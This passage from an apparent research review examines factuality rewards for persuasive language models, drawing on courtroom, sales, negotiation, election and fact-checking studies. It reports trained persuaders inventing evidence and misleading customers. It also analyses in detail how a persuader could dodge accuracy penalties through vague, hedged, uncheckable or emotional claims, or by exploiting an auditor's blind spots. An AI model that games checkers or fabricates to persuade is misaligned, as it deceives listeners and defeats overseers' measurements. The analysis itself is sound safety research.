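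A penalty for each fabricated claim would remove this flaw. At 0.3 per claim, six fabrications would subtract 1.8 from the reward, twice the largest possible persuasion reward. The auditor already extracts the claims one by one, so the extra work would be small. But if it mistakenly split one fabrication into three claims, the penalty would triple. Wei and colleagues didn't test this version.

The paper also does not report the share of claims that were true after penalized training. The falls of 55% to 72% cover everything on the list, including fabrication, threats and false authority, and coercion accounts for most of the improvement. A persuader that stopped dictating the juror's belief but still invented one witness in every game would score much better on this measure while being little more accurate. The experiment therefore shows that joint training can reduce misaligned persuasion,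 but not that it produces high claim accuracy.

### Why recognizing fabrication did not help

Alongside the persuasion reward, Wei and colleagues added a second training task that might help the persuader recognize any fabrications that come from hallucination. The persuader saw the trial so far and a statement, and had to say whether the statement was true.

Real evidence items averaged about 33 words and fabrications about 10, so a model could have told them apart by length. To prevent that, the researchers also included real items with one detail changed, and paraphrases that kept the meaning. Each of the four kinds of statement had 481 examples.

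After the extra training, the persuaders identified fabrications almost perfectly, but they used nearly as many misaligned strategies per game as persuaders without it. The high accuracy may slightly overstate their ability, because the test statements all appear to have been fabrications, in which case a model that called everything false would have scored 100%. But the training data contained as many true statements as false ones, so it would not have taught the model to call everything false.

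The more important reason is that the reward for persuasion had not changed. The second task rewarded correct answers to questions about a claim, but it didn't lower the score of an argument that contained the claim, so a persuader could label a forged confession as false when asked and still earn more by presenting it to the juror. Training with the penalty, by contrast, reduced misaligned strategies without making the persuader much better at identifying fabrications.

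This suggests that a factuality reward has to score the persuader's own messages. It also means that a model's fact-checking performance is poor evidence of how truthfully it will argue.

### How far the courtroom shapes the result

According to the juror's prompt, the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence, but what the prosecutor reveals "is always true". A forged confession therefore counts as much as a real one. In one game, an 8B persuader cited three exhibits by number, including a recorded confession, although the list contained no such numbers. The juror couldn't check them and had instructions not to doubt them. The stubborn juror also demands decisive proof, which the prosecutor can't supply honestly in many trials. Together, these instructions give the persuader an unusually strong incentive to fabricate evidence.

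The experiment may exaggerate how much persuasiveness a model loses when it stops fabricating, because the listener couldn't check its claims. An invented document would be less useful against a defence lawyer or a suspicious listener, and a model caught inventing one could lose all its credibility. But real customers often can't check a sales pitch either.

Another weakness is that the same model serves as juror, training auditor and auditor in the final evaluation. A persuader trained against this model could learn to distort evidence in ways it doesn't detect, and the final evaluation would miss the same distortions. Using the same model as juror makes this worse, because an argument that misleads the juror may well mislead the auditor too.

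Wei and colleagues offer some evidence against these concerns. Doctoral students in computer science reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.81. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but it is a limited check:

- Each game needed 11 verdicts, or 330 in all, so the reviewers disagreed with about 16. On the six most common strategies, agreement was 91% of 180 verdicts, which also leaves about 16 disagreements. Nearly all the errors were therefore in the strategies that mattered most.
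- The reviewers saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.
- The games came from untrained models and from penalized models at step 100. They included none from persuasion-only training, where fabrication was most common, and none from step 200, where a persuader would have had the most time to learn the auditor's blind spots.

The researchers repeated the evaluation with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the stubborn juror. The trade-offs looked similar, and the penalized persuaders that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini again had the best balance. The gains in persuasion therefore did not come only from one juror's quirks, although the two language models may share some weaknesses.

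Two further tests used the persuaders outside the courtroom. In one, taken from earlier work on deceptive dialogue, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house with up to five known features. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient using up to five known facts. Persuasion-only training in the courtroom increased fabrication in both settings. The penalty's benefits also carried over, and coercion again fell more than distortion. The nutrition test adds little variety because it has only 28 versions of the same situation.

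Finally, Wei and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter persuader and saw the same pattern. Misalignment rose under the persuasion reward, and combining GPT-5.4-mini's clean games with the penalty gave a better balance. This makes it less likely that the findings apply only to the smallest models, though 14 billion parameters is still small for a language model. None of these tests used human jurors. They also don't report using a different auditor in any of the tests, so the human review remains the only independent check on the measure of misalignment.

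### Sales agents with checks on facts

Companies that use persuasive models have a practical reason to want accuracy, because a sales agent that quotes the wrong price or promises a nonexistent service can do real damage. In *AI-Salesman*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for telemarketing. Their reward was a weighted sum of four parts. The main one favoured reasoning that was fluent and made an expert's reply more probable. The others compared the model's reply with the expert's in meaning and length, and checked its format. No part checked facts directly, although copying an expert who knew the product should help with accuracy.

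GPT-4 then rated the replies from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including factual correctness. Averaged over six parts of a sales call, factual correctness was 5.3 for the original model, 5.6 for a model trained only to imitate the sales conversations and 6.3 for the full method. When the customer raised an objection, the full method's replies followed the sales guidelines better than the imitation-only model's (6.24 against 5.19) and met the customer's needs better (6.22 against 5.22), but their factual correctness was almost the same (4.65 against 4.64).

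The lack of improvement in handling objections is notable because that is where a salesperson has most to gain from saying whatever will work. It isn't clear that training caused the pattern, because the full method also used a library of sales scripts during the conversation and the imitation-only model did not.

Zeng and colleagues worked on a harder test, with real customers. Their agent works for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, and telephones hotel managers to ask for lower room prices. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with three kinds of reward:

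- A reward model learned from 6,632 examples of better and worse replies, many of them written or labelled by language experts and human negotiators. It was the main score and favoured replies that sounded human and persuasive.
- A language model acting as judge deducted points for breaking rules. Accepting a price above the permitted maximum cost 20 points, and assuming that a hotel had agreed when it hadn't cost 30.
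- Short programs searched for fixed patterns, such as mixed languages or internal company terms.

Zeng and colleagues say that the programs also checked numbers. But in their list of which reward handled which problem, the reward model and the judge cover matching prices to rooms and dates, and the programs cover formatting.

The judge's and programs' points add up to a total *E*, which can't go below −100 or above 100. The final reward is

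$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{main}}\,(1 + E/100) & \text{if } r_{\text{main}} > 0 \\ r_{\text{main}}\,(1 - E/100) & \text{if } r_{\text{main}} < 0 \end{cases}$$

A violation therefore reduces the main reward by a percentage. If an honest reply scores 10 and a reply with a forbidden price scores 12, a 20% deduction lowers the second to 9.6, just below the honest reply. If the forbidden reply scores 13, the same deduction leaves it at 10.4, still above the honest reply. Several violations together can remove the whole reward, but one serious violation doesn't, as it would with a gate.

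Three experts rated 30 real conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 4.63, compared with 3.43 for the original model and 4.30 for a version trained with GRPO. On 45 conversations that an earlier model had handled badly, the agent fixed the problem without introducing a new one in 34 cases, compared with 20 for the GRPO version.

In 9,653 live conversations, the company then compared the agent with its older dialogue system, which works from the customer's recognized intentions. Hotels accepted 25.3% of the agent's price requests, up from 19.3% with the older system. Zeng and colleagues report that this is about the level human negotiators reach. The share of hotels that responded after the opening line also rose, from 46.7% to 58.9%.

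These results show that a persuader trained with several checks can persuade people outside a simulation, but not how much the checks contributed, because the older system differed in every other respect too. The study also did not separately measure whether the agent's claims were accurate, so a conversation could receive a high rating and end in a lower price even if the agent had made something up.

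One reply that Zeng and colleagues present as a success raises that possibility. The agent was trying to lower the price of a room at an e-sports hotel, which caters to competitive video game players, and told the manager that "several nearby e-sports hotels have already lowered prices". According to the published prompt, the agent knows only its target price and the current price, and must not fabricate information. None of the judge's published rules deducts points for an invented statement about competitors. In one training example, annotators preferred a reply that made a similar claim about nearby hotels. The main reward could therefore have taught the agent to make such claims, and a checker would have had little to verify in this one because it names no hotel and gives no price.

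## Vague, hedged and uncheckable claims

A penalty for false claims only works on statements that a checker can show to be false. A persuader can therefore avoid the penalty by telling the truth or by making claims that nobody can check, and the second requires no knowledge of the facts.

Suppose a persuader would like to claim that serious injuries in Fenbridge fell by 60%. The real fall, from 40 to 28, was 30%. The persuader can keep much of the impression without making the false claim:

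| Move | Example | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the number | "Serious injuries fell sharply." | Confirm that injuries fell, but not that the fall was sharp |
| Hedging | "Some experts say the limit may have cut injuries by more than half." | Look for any expert who has said so |
| Characterizing | "The results in Fenbridge were astonishing." | Nothing, because this is a judgement |
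| Predicting or valuing | "Your street will be safer within a year." | Nothing until the year has passed |

Dropping the number or hedging produces a weaker claim that a checker may well rate as true. The other moves usually remove the sentence from the score, because checkers such as VeriScore discard statements that no source could confirm or refute. Under a precision reward, all of these moves score better than stating the false figure.

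### When a persuader turns vague

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large a penalty it takes. A specific claim adds 0.30 to the persuasion reward and is false 30% of the time, and the checker catches every false one. A vague claim adds only 0.15, but the checker flags just 2% of them. If each flagged claim costs *p*, the average rewards are

$$\text{specific: } 0.30 - 0.30p, \qquad \text{vague: } 0.15 - 0.02p, \qquad \text{silence: } 0$$

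| Penalty *p* | Specific claim | Vague claim | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Specific |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.14 | Specific |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.14 | Vague |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | Vague |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.09 | Vague |
| 8 | −2.10 | −0.01 | Silence |

The persuader switches to vague claims once the penalty exceeds 0.15/0.28, or about 0.54, and stops making claims only above 0.15/0.02, or 7.5. At the first threshold, the share of flagged claims drops from 30% to 2%. To a developer tracking that share, the persuader would appear much more honest, although its information about Fenbridge has not improved.

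The penalty at which the persuader turns vague depends heavily on how often its specific claims are false. If only 5% were false, it would stay specific until the penalty reached 5, and if 2% or fewer were false, it would never gain by turning vague. Giving the persuader better information, for instance through a search tool, may therefore improve accuracy more than raising the penalty. A persuader that could tell which of its claims were false would be vague only about those.

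Checker errors have the opposite effect. Suppose the checker also flags 10% of true specific claims because it can't find a source for them. It then flags 37% of all specific claims, and the threshold falls to 0.43. An overly strict checker can thus lead the model to omit accurate details as well as false ones.

### What the courtroom audit leaves out

The penalty that Wei and colleagues used in their courtroom training has an opening of this kind. Their auditor counts only invented specifics as fabrications. Other statements that go beyond the evidence go on a second list, called "other unsupported", and add nothing to the count. That list takes in:

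- characterizations, such as "suspicious" or "consistent with guilt"
- conclusions drawn from the evidence, "however unjustified"
- statements about what is missing, such as that no witness saw something
- anything the auditor is unsure about.

The separate check for misrepresentation covers only part of this gap. It catches arguments that present speculative evidence as a definite finding, but it exempts aggressive inferences from correctly stated evidence and general rhetoric such as "the evidence is overwhelming".

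Wei and colleagues found that a language model could not reliably identify fabrication when simply asked to, and a narrow definition gives it something concrete to look for. A narrow definition also lets a prosecutor draw conclusions, as a prosecutor must. But when used as a training signal, it favours a persuader that replaces a checkable claim, such as "a neighbour saw him take the bag", with a vague one, such as "he behaved exactly as a thief would".

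It is unknown whether the trained persuaders did this. The auditor lists the "other unsupported" claims for each game, so they would have been easy to count, but the paper doesn't report how their number changed during training.

In a published transcript of the stolen bag case, for example, a persuader trained with the penalty called the defendants' explanations "highly incriminating", wrote of "deliberate away-from-the-light conduct", and said that one man's remark on arrest was "not the language of a person trying to be honest". None of these phrases contains an invented fact that a reader could check. But the persuader trained without a penalty also treated that remark as a sign of guilt, so the transcripts can't show that the penalty made such characterizations more common.

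The juror had instructions to "heavily discount weak, vague, or merely rhetorical arguments", which should have made vagueness less attractive than usual. Yet in the stolen-bag case, an argument with no new evidence still shifted its judgment considerably. A listener without such instructions might be easier to persuade with such arguments.

### How politicians respond to fact-checks

Persuasion researchers don't seem to have measured whether a factuality penalty makes a language model vaguer. The closest evidence comes from *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026), a field experiment that followed 55 mid-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. The researchers worked with Pagella Politica, an Italian fact-checking organization. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose one politician who had made an incorrect statement the week before. Pagella Politica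 then published a fact-check of the statement and tagged the politician on Twitter.

The fact-checked politicians made fewer incorrect statements afterwards than their colleagues did. The drop was about a quarter of a standard deviation and lasted for up to eight weeks. But they did not make more correct statements. Instead, as the calculation predicts, they made fewer statements overall, and a larger share of those were unverifiable.

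Only ten politicians received a fact-check, so the estimate could easily have been due to chance. To test this, Mattozzi and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,100 times, each time pretending that the fact-checks had gone to other politicians who could have been chosen. None of these imaginary fact-checks had as large an effect as the real ones. The pattern also appeared in a pilot study and an observational study. Across all three datasets, a fact-checker could have verified only 2,257 of the politicians' 62,918 statements, or less than 4%.

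A politician can avoid fact-checks by being vague or by saying nothing. A model being trained to persuade earns no persuasion reward for silence, so it has more reason than a politician to choose vagueness over silence.

### What preference training does to vague language

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied how training for user satisfaction changes a model's language. They took their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for the truth. Three of the types they measured matter here:

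- Empty rhetoric is fluent language that adds no substance.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers, such as "many experts say", that avoid a firm statement.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

They also measured paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. A language model labelled answers that small open models gave before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that evaluators like. The table shows the increases, apparently in percentage points, on three sets of questions.

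| Type | Shopping advice | 100 assistant roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

In the shopping scenarios, the assistant is given some or all of the products' features, but the customer sees only the prices. One customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. The assistant had been told that one of the three televisions had an LED screen and had no information about the other two. Before training, it told the customer this. After training, it didn't claim that either of the other two had an OLED screen, but said they "could potentially deliver" deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, which are advantages of OLED screens.

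This training had no penalty for falsehood, so it doesn't test whether penalties cause vagueness. The calculation predicts bold claims when there is no penalty, and in the shopping scenarios unverified claims did rise about twice as much as weasel words. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, one model claimed the product had it 67.9% of the time, up from 11.8%.

Vague answers also seem to have done less damage than bold ones. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each type of language lowered the value of what customers chose. After training, unverified claims were associated with a loss of 0.53 on their scale, while weasel words and empty rhetoric had no clear effect. A penalty that turned unverified claims into vague ones might therefore help customers, even if it didn't make the model more honest. But these are correlations from a model that was free to make bold claims.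 A model that had to rely on vague language might learn to mislead people with it.

The labels are also uncertain, because people who judged the same answers barely agreed on which ones contained these types of language. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.03 and 0.18. The model's labels matched the majority's judgment in 70% to 90% of cases.

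Prompting alone can produce many vague answers. In tests of five models from 2024, with no further training, weasel words were the most common of the measured types in political answers, appearing in 36% to 83% of answers to political opinion questions, depending on the model. When a prompt gave Llama-3.3-70B a political viewpoint to take, its use of empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36%.

### How people react to hedges and missing numbers

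The calculation assumes that a vague claim is half as persuasive as a specific one, but research on people doesn't give a single figure. Experiments summarized in *From Delays to Densities* (2024) found that hedges make arguments less persuasive, and make them seem less sound and their authors less credible. However, people trust descriptions of medical research more when they contain hedges, perhaps because they expect scientists to be cautious.

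The effect of hedging also depends on how researchers measure success. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) analysed short debate arguments that people had rated for quality, and comments from a Reddit forum where users mark the replies that changed their minds. Hedging had contrasting effects on rated quality and on actual persuasion. A reward model trained on quality ratings could therefore teach a language model to hedge too much or too little to persuade people.

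Hedges persuade best when they express a personal view and suggest high likelihood, according to research by Demi Oba, Jonah Berger and Reihane Boghrati described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator*. So "I think this will probably work" should persuade better than "this might work". The first is also harder to check, because it is partly a statement about the speaker's opinion.

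Leaving out numbers can be persuasive too. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) had members of the public describe probabilities to others, and academic researchers describe findings to policymakers. An incentive to persuade made both groups 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers. They slanted their words more than their numbers, and their audiences were persuaded.

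Language models have tended to hedge less than people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that human persuaders in a quiz experiment used hedges roughly 40% more often than the models did. A factuality penalty would push models to hedge more.

### What a sceptical listener infers

A persuader trained with a perfect factuality reward would never say anything false, but it could still choose how precise to be. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s. Paul Milgrom, Sanford Grossman and others showed that vagueness should not help a persuader when listeners are fully rational.

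Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, a whole number from 0 to 5, and may stay silent but can't lie. A seller with a 5 will reveal it, since no buyer could think better of the product. Buyers will then take silence to mean 4 or less, so a seller with a 4 will reveal that, and so on down the scale. Giving a range doesn't help the seller either. If a seller says "between 2 and 5", a rational buyer assumes 2, because a seller with a 3 would have said "between 3 and 5". Similarly, a sceptical reader would take "injuries fell sharply" to mean the smallest fall that anyone could call sharp.

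Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, studied vague claims in a laboratory experiment with 158 people. Senders earned more when the receiver guessed a high number, and receivers earned more when they guessed accurately. Some senders could give any range that contained the true number, and they usually gave the range from the true number up to 5. Most guesses were either the bottom of the range, from sceptical receivers, or the middle, from naive ones. For "between 2 and 5", the middle is 3.5. Roughly half of the receivers were naive, so vagueness raised senders' earnings, although receivers became more sceptical with practice.

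The listener's scepticism changes the value of a vague claim in the earlier calculation. The next table keeps everything else the same.

| Value of a vague claim | Persuader turns vague above | Persuader falls silent above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 12.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.54 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 2.5 |
| 0.02 | Never | 1.0 |

Even a small penalty makes the persuader vague when the listener is very naive, but when the listener is very sceptical, the persuader keeps making specific claims until the penalty reaches 1 and then stays silent.

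A developer could discourage vagueness by training against a sceptical simulated listener, but this helps only if the penalty for inventing specifics is large enough. Without a penalty, persuaders trained against a stubborn simulated juror learned to invent the proof needed to convince it.

The economic argument also assumes that the listener knows how much the speaker knows. If a town never recorded its injuries by street, a vague answer about residential streets is the best available, and a listener who assumes the worst will be wrong.

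### Honest hedging and evasion

A factuality reward should encourage some hedges. With only two years of figures from Fenbridge, "the lower limit probably explains part of the fall" is more accurate than "the lower limit caused the fall". But a reader can't tell from the wording alone why a speaker hedged. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people also hedge to be polite and to protect their credibility in case they are wrong.

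One way to tell an honest hedge from an evasive one is to check whether it follows the speaker's own uncertainty. In a similar test, Liang and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to a statement, read from its answer to a multiple-choice question, with what it told the customer. Their index is 0 when a model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after the model was trained for user satisfaction. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it.

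When a product's feature was unknown, one of the models conveyed this in 62.3% of cases before training and 9.7% afterwards. Over the same training, weasel words became more common in shopping advice. A count of hedging words would therefore miss the drop in admissions of ignorance.

Disclosure theory suggests another test, in which a developer gives a persuader the same case twice, once with a figure that helps its side and once with a figure that hurts it. An honest persuader would be about equally precise in both versions. One that wrote "injuries fell by 30%" in the first and "the picture is mixed" in the second would be using vagueness to hide bad news. The developer would already know both figures, so the test wouldn't require a web search.

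### Making vagueness costly

The simplest remedy is to include uncheckable claims in the total when calculating accuracy. The Fenbridge message makes three true claims, one false claim and one uncheckable appeal to parents. If all five count, its score is 60%. The persuader then gains nothing by replacing the false claim with a vague one, because the score stays at 60%.

The rule also penalizes the appeal to parents, which is a legitimate opinion. Policy arguments need value judgements, and prosecutors need to draw inferences. Applying the rule would require a reliable way to identify unacceptable vagueness, and the low agreement among people in the *Machine Bullshit* study suggests this would be difficult.

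Penalizing vagueness can increase falsehood. In the original calculation, a penalty of 0.13 for each vague claim makes the persuader prefer specific claims whenever the penalty for a false claim is below 1. At a false-claim penalty of 0.8, a persuader that would otherwise be vague would return to making specific claims, 30% of which are false. The vagueness penalty would help only if the persuader also had a way to make its specific claims more accurate.

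A developer could instead reward specific claims that the checker supports. A bonus of 0.20 per supported claim adds an average of 0.14 per specific claim, because 70% of specific claims are true. This raises the threshold for turning vague from 0.54 to 1.04. But the bonus also rewards irrelevant true claims, as the experiments on filler showed.

Requiring precision has a different drawback, since senders may choose to say nothing. In the experiment by Deversi and colleagues, some senders had to state the exact number or stay silent. Those with low numbers mostly stayed silent, and senders disclosed anything in only 51.5% of cases, compared with 75% when ranges were allowed. Naive receivers still made smaller mistakes than they did with ranges. For receivers as a whole, the improvement was statistically clear only after the researchers excluded senders who had not used their best strategy.

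Another remedy is to make the hedge itself checkable. The persuader attaches a probability to each claim, and the trainer scores it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better. For a claim that is true 70% of the time, the average scores are:

| Stated confidence | Average Brier score |
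|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.210 |
| 95% | 0.273 |

The honest answer scores best, so the persuader gains nothing by being too cautious or too confident. Current models still express confidence poorly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. It also describes a fine-tuning method that made models' hedges better match their uncertainty.

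Luo and colleagues used a coarser version of this idea, teaching a model to label the reliability of its reasoning steps. On an 8-billion-parameter model, their full method raised the combined score for precision and recall from 65.6 to 70.6, while training the model to decline when unsure cut it to 30.2. These experiments had no persuasion reward.

Adding one would distort the confidence score. Suppose belief change rises by 0.02 for every 10 percentage points of stated confidence, and the trainer subtracts *w* times the Brier score. For a claim that is true 70% of the time, the confidence *c* that earns the highest reward is

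$$c = 0.7 + \frac{0.1}{w}$$

The persuader does best by stating 80% when *w* = 1 and 90% when *w* = 0.5. A larger weight reduces the exaggeration but never removes it as long as confidence persuades. The trainer could avoid this by hiding the stated probability from the listener, but the words the listener reads could still be overconfident.

Scoring a model's confidence in a claim requires knowing whether the claim turned out to be true. For a prediction such as "Your street will be safer within a year", developers won't know until after training has finished, although they could train on past predictions whose results they already know. A value judgment such as "A child's safety matters more than a minute of driving" will never have an outcome to score against.

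## From evidence to stories, emotion and moral appeals

A persuader that loses reward for false claims doesn't have to replace them with vague ones. It can stop arguing from facts and rely on a story, a shared value or a feeling. Here is another invented message in favour of the lower speed limit:

> You know the sound of a car going too fast. You look up, count the children and breathe out. You already slow down on your own street because you are a good neighbour. It's only fair to ask the same of everyone else.

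The message describes a scene, compliments the reader and appeals to fairness, but a fact-checker would find almost nothing to check. Under a penalty for each false claim, it scores as well as a message full of true claims. If it has no checkable claims, the share that are true is zero divided by zero, so the developer has to choose a value. Counting the message as fully accurate would rank it above any message with a single false claim.

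Rewards that count supported claims are harder to game. The formula by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, gives this message 0 for precision. But if the persuader adds one true sentence saying that Fenbridge changed its limit in 2019, and changes nothing else, claim accuracy becomes 100% and the formula gives 0.5.

Stories can also contain falsehoods that a checker is unlikely to catch. "A car hit my neighbour's son last spring" is false if a language model writes it, because a model has no neighbours. A reward that penalizes only contradicted claims would miss it, as it would miss an invented statistic about a small town.

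### The price of leaving facts behind

The best estimate of what a persuader would lose comes from experiments that varied the model's prompt. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight prompts for each political chat. The table shows the average persuasion effects and, for the third experiment, the number of checkable claims per chat.

| Prompt | Main instruction | Persuasion effect (points) | Difference from plain prompt | Claims per chat |
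|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | 10.6 | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Use any of the other strategies, or none | 9.7 | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from parliamentary debates | 9.6 | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 8.4 | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible | 8.3 | | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | 8.3 | −0.02 | 6.9 |
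| Moral reframing | Connect the policy to the listener's values | 7.6 | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | 6.8 | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The researchers report totals of 10.60 for the information prompt and 8.34 for the plain one. Adding each difference to 8.34 gives the other totals.

On these figures, a persuader that switched from information to storytelling would lose about 2.3 points, or a fifth of its effect. It would lose about 3 points by switching to moral reframing and nearly 4 by switching to deep canvassing. Because it would keep most of its effect in each case, a model could realistically respond to a strong factuality reward by making one of these switches.

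None of the prompts banned facts, and the storytelling chats contained more claims than the plain ones, so their effect can't be credited to stories alone. The estimated effect of storytelling also varied between rounds of the experiments, from 0.80 points below the plain prompt to 0.75 points above it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain the ranking either. Across the prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced almost as many claims as the debate prompt but was about 2 points less persuasive. The content of the claims also seems to matter, and learning that other people support a policy may be less convincing than learning what the policy does.

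The loss in persuasiveness might be smaller after training. These models followed a short description of each strategy and had not been trained to tell better stories. With reinforcement learning, a model would try many stories, and training would reinforce the ones that worked. Deep canvassing may also have done worse because chats averaged seven turns and the model had to use some of them to ask questions.

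The same experiments show how a claim-based measure can miss the switch. Comparing the sample sizes behind two sets of results suggests that, in the third experiment, about 26% of chats under the seven other prompts had no accuracy score, compared with 0.3% under the information prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues left chats without claims out of their accuracy averages, which probably explains the missing scores.

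### When the switch would pay

Results from the second British experiment show how large λ, the weight on accuracy in a weighted-sum reward, must be before a model earns a higher reward by dropping the information strategy.

| Model | Prompt | Persuasion effect (points) | Claim accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Information | 14.7 | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | Other prompts | 11.0 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | Information | 9.9 | 73% |
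| GPT-4o | Other prompts | 8.2 | 82% |

Switching would lower GPT-4.5's persuasion by 3.7 points and raise its accuracy by almost 15 percentage points, so it increases the reward once λ exceeds about 0.25. For GPT-4o the threshold is about 0.19. The other prompts include debate and mega, which also produce many claims, so a switch to pure storytelling could have a different threshold. If the reward counted chats without claims as fully accurate, both thresholds would probably be lower.

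This calculation assumes that the model's facts stay as unreliable as they were. A persuader that learned to use only true facts would have much less reason to switch, if true facts persuade as well as false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that true facts do. After the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. They also told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information, and its persuasion effect did not rise significantly. That was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A persuader should therefore have the most reason to switch when it can't find enough true facts, or can't tell which of its facts are true.

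### Election chatbots without facts

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing persuasion without facts. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris model had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The paper also reports similar experiments on elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, so people who don't know this might react differently.

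Facts and evidence, for instance about policy, persuaded people more than discussion of the candidates' personal qualities. Lin and colleagues also found that the model became less persuasive when they forbade it to use facts and evidence. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that this restriction may make the model's conversation worse in general, for example by forcing it to dodge a direct question. The drop in persuasiveness would then reflect both the awkward restriction and the missing facts. A model that gradually learned to prefer stories would not face the same restriction, so its persuasiveness might drop less.

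In all three countries, models that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, Nature Asia reports, even though they were instructed to be truthful. A commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), attributes the problem to imbalances in the models' knowledge.

If that gap persisted in training, a factuality reward would penalize a model more when it argued for the right-wing candidate, so the model would gain more in that case by replacing factual claims with appeals to values. It could then learn to argue from evidence for one party and from emotion for the other, while its measured accuracy was equally high for both. This is an inference from prompted models, since the study did not train models with a factuality reward.

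### When facts had no advantage

Chen, Kalla and Le found no overall benefit from the information prompt. They ran two experiments with 19,145 participants in total, on raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 and on letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. They used the same information prompt as the British experiments and compared it with a plain instruction to persuade. The table shows results from the second experiment, in November 2025. The effect is the change in the share of participants who took the model's side, so it isn't comparable with points on the scale used in the British experiments.

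| Model | Plain prompt (percentage points) | Information prompt (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The differences for Claude, Grok and Gemini are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The drop for GPT-5 is more convincing because its predecessor, GPT-4.1, showed the same pattern in the first experiment, where asking for more facts reduced its persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7.

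To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies. Under the plain prompt, models appealed more to morals and values and cited fewer sources and numbers. GPT-5 also made unusually many calls to action, such as suggesting that the participant sign a petition. Each additional rating point for calls to action was associated with 0.38 more points of attitude change on a five-point scale. For sources and numbers, the figure was 0.007, indistinguishable from zero.

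These correlations don't show that calls to action persuade. A model may suggest a petition because the participant already seems to agree, in which case the change of mind came first. A persuasion reward could still reinforce such messages, and a factuality reward would rarely penalize them, because "call your representative this week" is neither true nor false.

Differences in topic may help explain why the two studies disagree. Many Americans have already heard the main facts about the minimum wage, while the British experiments covered 707 issues, including many that participants probably knew little about. The American study also used newer models. The plain prompt did not forbid facts, and a strong model that already uses the best evidence may gain little from instructions to add more. Chat length probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since conversations in both studies lasted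 about seven turns.

Research on messages written by people also supports the use of stories. *Ripping Yarn* (Gooch, 2018) found that politicians' stories about individuals affected by an issue can change attitudes. Deep canvassing was the weakest strategy in the British chats, but it reduced prejudice against transgender people for months when David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested it with human canvassers in 2016. A conversation at the door may build more trust than a chatbot can, or the benefit of listening may only appear later.

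The difference in persuasive effect between formats can change over time. In the first British experiment, a chat with GPT-4o moved people by 8.8 points and a 200-word text moved them by 6.1. A month later, the effects were 3.2 and 3.0, so the chat's lead had almost disappeared. The lead of facts over stories might also shrink, or it might grow if people remember the facts.

### Has training caused the switch?

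Nobody seems to have shown that a factuality reward makes a language model rely less on evidence and more on stories or emotion. The reasons to expect this shift come from how the rewards work and from experiments with prompts.

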